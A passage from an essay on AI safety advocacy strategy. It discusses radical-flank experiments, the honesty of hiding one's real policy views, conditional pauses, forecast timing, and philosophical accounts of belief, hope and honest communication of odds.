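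*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, similarly argues that advocates can change political will. It counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, compared with a handful in early 2023. A campaigner who judged by the politics of 2023 would have underestimated how many politicians would discuss the subject. But the essay counts only about three who push for safety even when it puts them at some disadvantage. Its author admits a stake in the argument, since CeSIA does advocacy.

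### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Some campaigners hope that demanding a treaty will help a more modest law pass even if the treaty fails, because the law will look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call a movement's more extreme groups its radical flank. A radical flank might help moderates in this way, or harm them by making the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with a total of 2,772 Americans. Participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use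 of fossil fuels within a year. It either organised peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| Attitude to the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights experiment (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate experiment (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate experiment (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

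Radical tactics therefore helped the moderate group a little, but radical demands had no significant effect on support for it in either experiment. They did reduce support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group was 4.46 when it asked for better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop eating animals. A call for a total halt to AI development is a radical demand, and most of the people who make it use peaceful tactics, so these results don't suggest that the call will help a more modest campaign.

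*Centrist by Comparison* is more encouraging. In its six survey experiments, adding extreme proposals to a debate made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist and raised support for them. This may be compatible with the finding of Simpson and his co-authors, who measured support for an organisation rather than for policies. For example, calling for a halt could make licensing look moderate without increasing support for the group that proposes the halt.

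Even the effect of tactics may not be reliable. Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast more likely. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a larger experiment with 8,001 people in France, found no evidence that extreme protests helped a moderate group, and found that they reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, a radical flank helped the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them.

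None of these experiments was about AI or could measure whether a law passed. The Austrian result also raises a problem of honesty. Moderates who dislike sabotage can truthfully say so, but if they distance themselves from a demand they privately agree with, they mislead the people they are trying to persuade.

### Feasible demands and hidden views

In 2023 Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author identified only as Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of doing this. They had met many people who thought AGI development should ideally stop but considered this infeasible. These people therefore argued for something milder and kept quiet about their real view, because they thought stating it would reduce their influence. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even if every sentence is literally true, because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

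Leahy and Gabe also think it defeats its own purpose. People kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with a halt, and each person who stayed silent made that easier to believe. This silence helped keep a halt outside the "Overton window", the range of policies that people can propose without seeming extreme. American supporters of climate policy who wrongly thought they were in a minority may have been in the same position. Leahy and Gabe particularly disliked responsible scaling policies, under which companies make if-then safety commitments while continuing to build more powerful models. They argued that publicly endorsing these policies suggested there was an acceptable way to continue.

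One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. It becomes dishonest only if she conceals that she would prefer $20. This seems right, but it doesn't answer most of the complaint, since Leahy and Gabe objected mainly to concealment. Another reader asked whether most people at the organisations they criticised really wanted a halt. Leahy and Gabe didn't say how many did, and an accusation like theirs can make people who honestly disagree look like cowards.

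The head of CeSIA gives the more specific example of a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI. The submission didn't name a single risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the rest. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also reports that, of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, 15 contained the word "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". These counts don't show how many organisations were hiding their views, because many may not have been worried about either. But an official who read all the submissions would have learned very little about what the most worried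 organisations believed.

People who state their real view can still make a more modest demand. Some researchers who think a permanent, well-enforced halt would be best have instead argued for a conditional pause. Companies would have to stop when tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and surviving there without help. They could continue only once they had good evidence that the danger wouldn't arise. Almost everyone can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies wouldn't have to give up anything they already do. Safety researchers could also study more capable models before the pause began.

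A conditional pause is harder to put in a slogan than "pause AI". Like the companies' if-then commitments, it relies on thresholds that outsiders can't easily check, and governments would have to start negotiating long before a model failed a test. Whether it is the better demand depends largely on how good the tests are and how much warning they give. A supporter who would prefer a permanent halt can honestly campaign for a conditional pause if she states that preference and acknowledges how much depends on the tests.

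### Forecasts and the timing of demands

Even if a campaigner's goal is unlikely, she can use forecasts to decide when and how to pursue it. In *Powerless Predictions* (2025), Anton Leicht asked why people who made such sophisticated AI forecasts had achieved so little in policy. He thinks AI laws mostly pass during short "windows", such as after a serious case of misuse or the first obvious wave of job losses. An organisation that starts preparing when the window opens is too late, and looks as if it has only just begun to care.

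Leicht therefore wants each organisation to bet on one narrow course of events. An organisation that expects job losses to come first would ally with unions and draft policies that both help displaced workers and make AI safer. If misuse came first instead, it would have little to offer, but another organisation that had bet on misuse would be ready. This works only if organisations make different bets, and Leicht trusts funders and founders to ensure that they do. He may be too optimistic, because people who read the same forecasts and apply to the same funders could easily all bet on the same future.

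Advocates who follow Leicht's advice use likelihood to choose an opportunity rather than a goal. Two organisations could both want a treaty, but one could prepare to ask for it after a cyberattack and the other after mass unemployment. But an organisation whose survival depends on one future has a strong reason to tell everyone that this future is coming. Leicht himself thinks campaigners exaggerated near-term harms in 2023 and lost credibility when the harms didn't appear.

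### Believing because belief helps

A campaigner who puts the chance of a treaty at 5% may find it hard to keep working, and might do better if she believed she would succeed. The mathematician W. K. Clifford would have told her not to believe this without evidence. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe but talks himself into sincerely believing it will arrive. The ship sinks with its passengers, and the owner collects the insurance. Clifford thinks the owner is guilty of their deaths, and would have been just as guilty of believing without evidence if the ship had arrived safely.

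The philosopher William James answered Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He argued that when the evidence can't settle an important question, and waiting has the same effect as choosing no, we may believe what we have reason to want to be true. Sometimes believing something helps make it true. In an earlier essay, *The Sentiment of Rationality*, James imagined a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. He jumps well if he is confident, but hesitates and falls if he doubts himself.

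Unlike the shipowner's belief, which can't make his ship any safer, the climber's belief affects his chance of success. Suppose he has a 40% chance of making the leap if he doubts himself and a 70% chance if he is confident. Before he makes up his mind, neither figure is uniquely correct, just as a forecast of an arms race can have two correct values. He can become confident and then believe, accurately, that he has a 70% chance. But this doesn't justify believing that he is certain to succeed. So James's example supports less wishful thinking than it first seems to, and a strict follower of Clifford could accept this much of it.

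J. David Velleman, in *Practical Reflection* (1989), argues that something like this happens whenever people form intentions. On his view, to intend to go to a rally on Saturday is to believe that one will go, and the belief comes true because people want to do what they expect of themselves. Someone deciding whether to go doesn't need evidence about what she will do, since whichever belief she settles on will be correct. Michael Bratman objects that people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. A forgetful cyclist, for example, can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while doubting that she will remember. But even if Bratman is right, people often know what they are about to do because they have decided to do it.

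Isaac Levi went further, claiming that deliberation crowds out prediction. On his view, a person who is deciding what to do shouldn't also estimate how likely she is to choose each option. He thought that if she is already certain she will reject an option, it isn't really one of her options. Alan Hájek replies in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that people can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. In any case, Levi's rule covers only the choice someone is making now, so Procrastinate can't use it to ignore what he will probably do next month.

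Berislav Marušić thinks people may sometimes set aside the evidence about their later actions too. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, when they know most who try will fail. He argues that a smoker can rationally believe she will stop, because stopping is up to her. If she only tried to predict whether she would stop, she would be avoiding responsibility for it. On this view, Procrastinate should perhaps resolve to write the review and accept the invitation, but the editor should use his record to judge whether he will write it.

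### From one's own acts to other people's

Each of these views could help a campaigner with her own part. She can resolve to campaign for ten years even though many campaigners give up sooner. But the treaty depends on presidents, legislators and perhaps millions of voters, and she can't decide what they will do.

The equation for a correct public forecast, p = f(p), gives a rough test of whether confidence is justified. For the campaigner, *p* is how likely she believes the treaty is, and *f(p)* is how likely it is once she believes that. The climber's confidence is justified because it raises his chance to 70%. Confidence may make the campaigner work harder, but the chance of a treaty might rise only from 5% to 5.001%, which supports a belief of 5.001%, not 60%. She could also get the same effect by working harder without changing her belief.

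The test gives a different result for someone with more control. A president learns something important about the treaty by deciding that her own country will slow down. She still has to estimate what the other country will do, and her decision may affect that too.

James tried to extend his argument to groups. He pointed out that a few robbers can loot a train because they can count on one another, while each passenger fears that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else joins in. If every passenger believed that the rest would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. This is another stag hunt. But if only one passenger believes this, he is likely to get shot. He needs a reason to think that the others believe it too, and he can't get one by working on his own state of mind.

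In *How to Share an Intention* (1997), Velleman suggests how two people can jointly decide something that neither can decide alone. One says "I will if you will", and the other answers that in that case she will too. Each has then decided her own part, and the two decisions together settle what both will do. This is easy for two people in a room, but two governments need a treaty and some way of checking on each other, and a million voters need an organisation that can tell each of them what the others have promised.

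### Hoping without expecting

The campaigner can work for a treaty without expecting to get one. In the comparison of demands, the treaty was the better choice even with a 7% chance of success. She may lack motivation, but some philosophers think hope can supply it without a false belief that she will probably succeed.

On a simple account, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible but not certain. In *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004), Philip Pettit thinks that serious hope also involves acting as if the outcome were going to happen, or at least had a good chance. People do something similar when they take precautions, acting as if something bad were going to happen without really expecting it. Pettit thinks this kind of hope can keep people from losing heart each time the evidence gets slightly worse. For example, a campaigner for a treaty would get little done if they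 recalculated its chances after every speech by a president.

Acting as if a treaty were likely can also lead to bad choices. If an advocate treats a 5% chance as 50%, she will value that chance ten times too highly and might refuse a modest law worth much more. Pettit's kind of hope therefore seems safer for carrying out a plan than for choosing one. She could use the 5% figure when deciding what to demand, then work without dwelling on it, and review it at set times or when something important changes.

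On Adrienne Martin's account in *How We Hope* (2013), a person can hope for an unlikely outcome without acting as if it were more likely. She compares two cancer patients who join a trial of a drug with less than a 1% chance of curing them. They want a cure equally and agree about the odds. One joins mainly to help future patients, while the other says the chance of a cure keeps her going. Martin argues that the second patient treats her desire for a cure as a good reason to imagine it, plan around it and draw strength from it. A campaigner could hope for a treaty in the same way and still tell a journalist that it probably won't happen.

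### Honesty about the odds

A campaigner might be honest with herself about the odds and still want other people to think success is likely, since they may join a campaign that seems to be winning. Suppose the treaty's true chance is 4% plus a tenth of whatever chance she publishes. An honest forecast would be about 4.4%, because publishing that figure makes it correct. If she publishes 60% instead, her forecast is false, because the true chance rises only to 10%. But the exaggeration has still added about 5.6 percentage points, worth 5.6 on the earlier scale.

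Her exaggeration can also do harm that she hasn't counted, because other people rely on her forecast in their own decisions. If officials believe a treaty is 60% likely, they may drop the modest law as unnecessary. That law had an expected value of 6, so losing it would outweigh the gain. People who discover the exaggeration may also discount her next warning. Clifford's shipowner at least believed what he told his passengers, but his mistake still harmed them, and the campaigner's exaggeration could harm her listeners too.

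People can mislead without stating anything false. Sam Altman had written that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. According to a reader of the essay by Leahy and Gabe, a senator raised this at a hearing in May 2023 but then asked about jobs, and Altman answered that question. After another witness pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, he said he most feared causing "significant harm to the world". This was presumably true, but someone who heard only that answer wouldn't have guessed that he had extinction in mind.

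Choosing what to emphasise isn't necessarily deceptive. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction made them least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. A campaigner who knows this can reasonably talk about another danger first, if she really is worried about it and says what she thinks about extinction when asked.

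She can avoid most of these problems by keeping three statements apart:

- Her forecast: there is a 5% chance of a treaty by 2030.
- Her conditional forecast: if both governments pay for ways to inspect each other's data centres, the chance is 20%.
- Her recommendation: both governments should pay for them.

Readers can then disagree with one statement and accept the others. They can also check that the figures are consistent. If there is a 20% chance that both governments pay, and the chance of a treaty is 20% if they do and 1.25% if they don't, the overall chance of a treaty is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 5%. The AI Futures Project also publishes its predictions and recommendations as separate scenarios.

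Governments that pay for inspections may do so because they already want a treaty, so the 20% conditional forecast partly reflects their existing support. But the recommendation depends on how likely a treaty would be if a campaign got reluctant governments to pay, which might be only 8%. A careful advocate would give this figure too, or at least say that the 20% isn't an estimate of what the spending would achieve.

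If people join only campaigns that they expect to win, organisers who admit that success is unlikely will lose support. A conditional pledge can reduce this problem. An employee of an AI company might promise to refuse certain work once 1,000 colleagues have made the same promise. She doesn't have to believe that they will, because her promise doesn't bind her until they have, and the organisers don't have to exaggerate, because they can publish the number of signatures. The difficulty is getting people to keep their word. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but far fewer people have moved.
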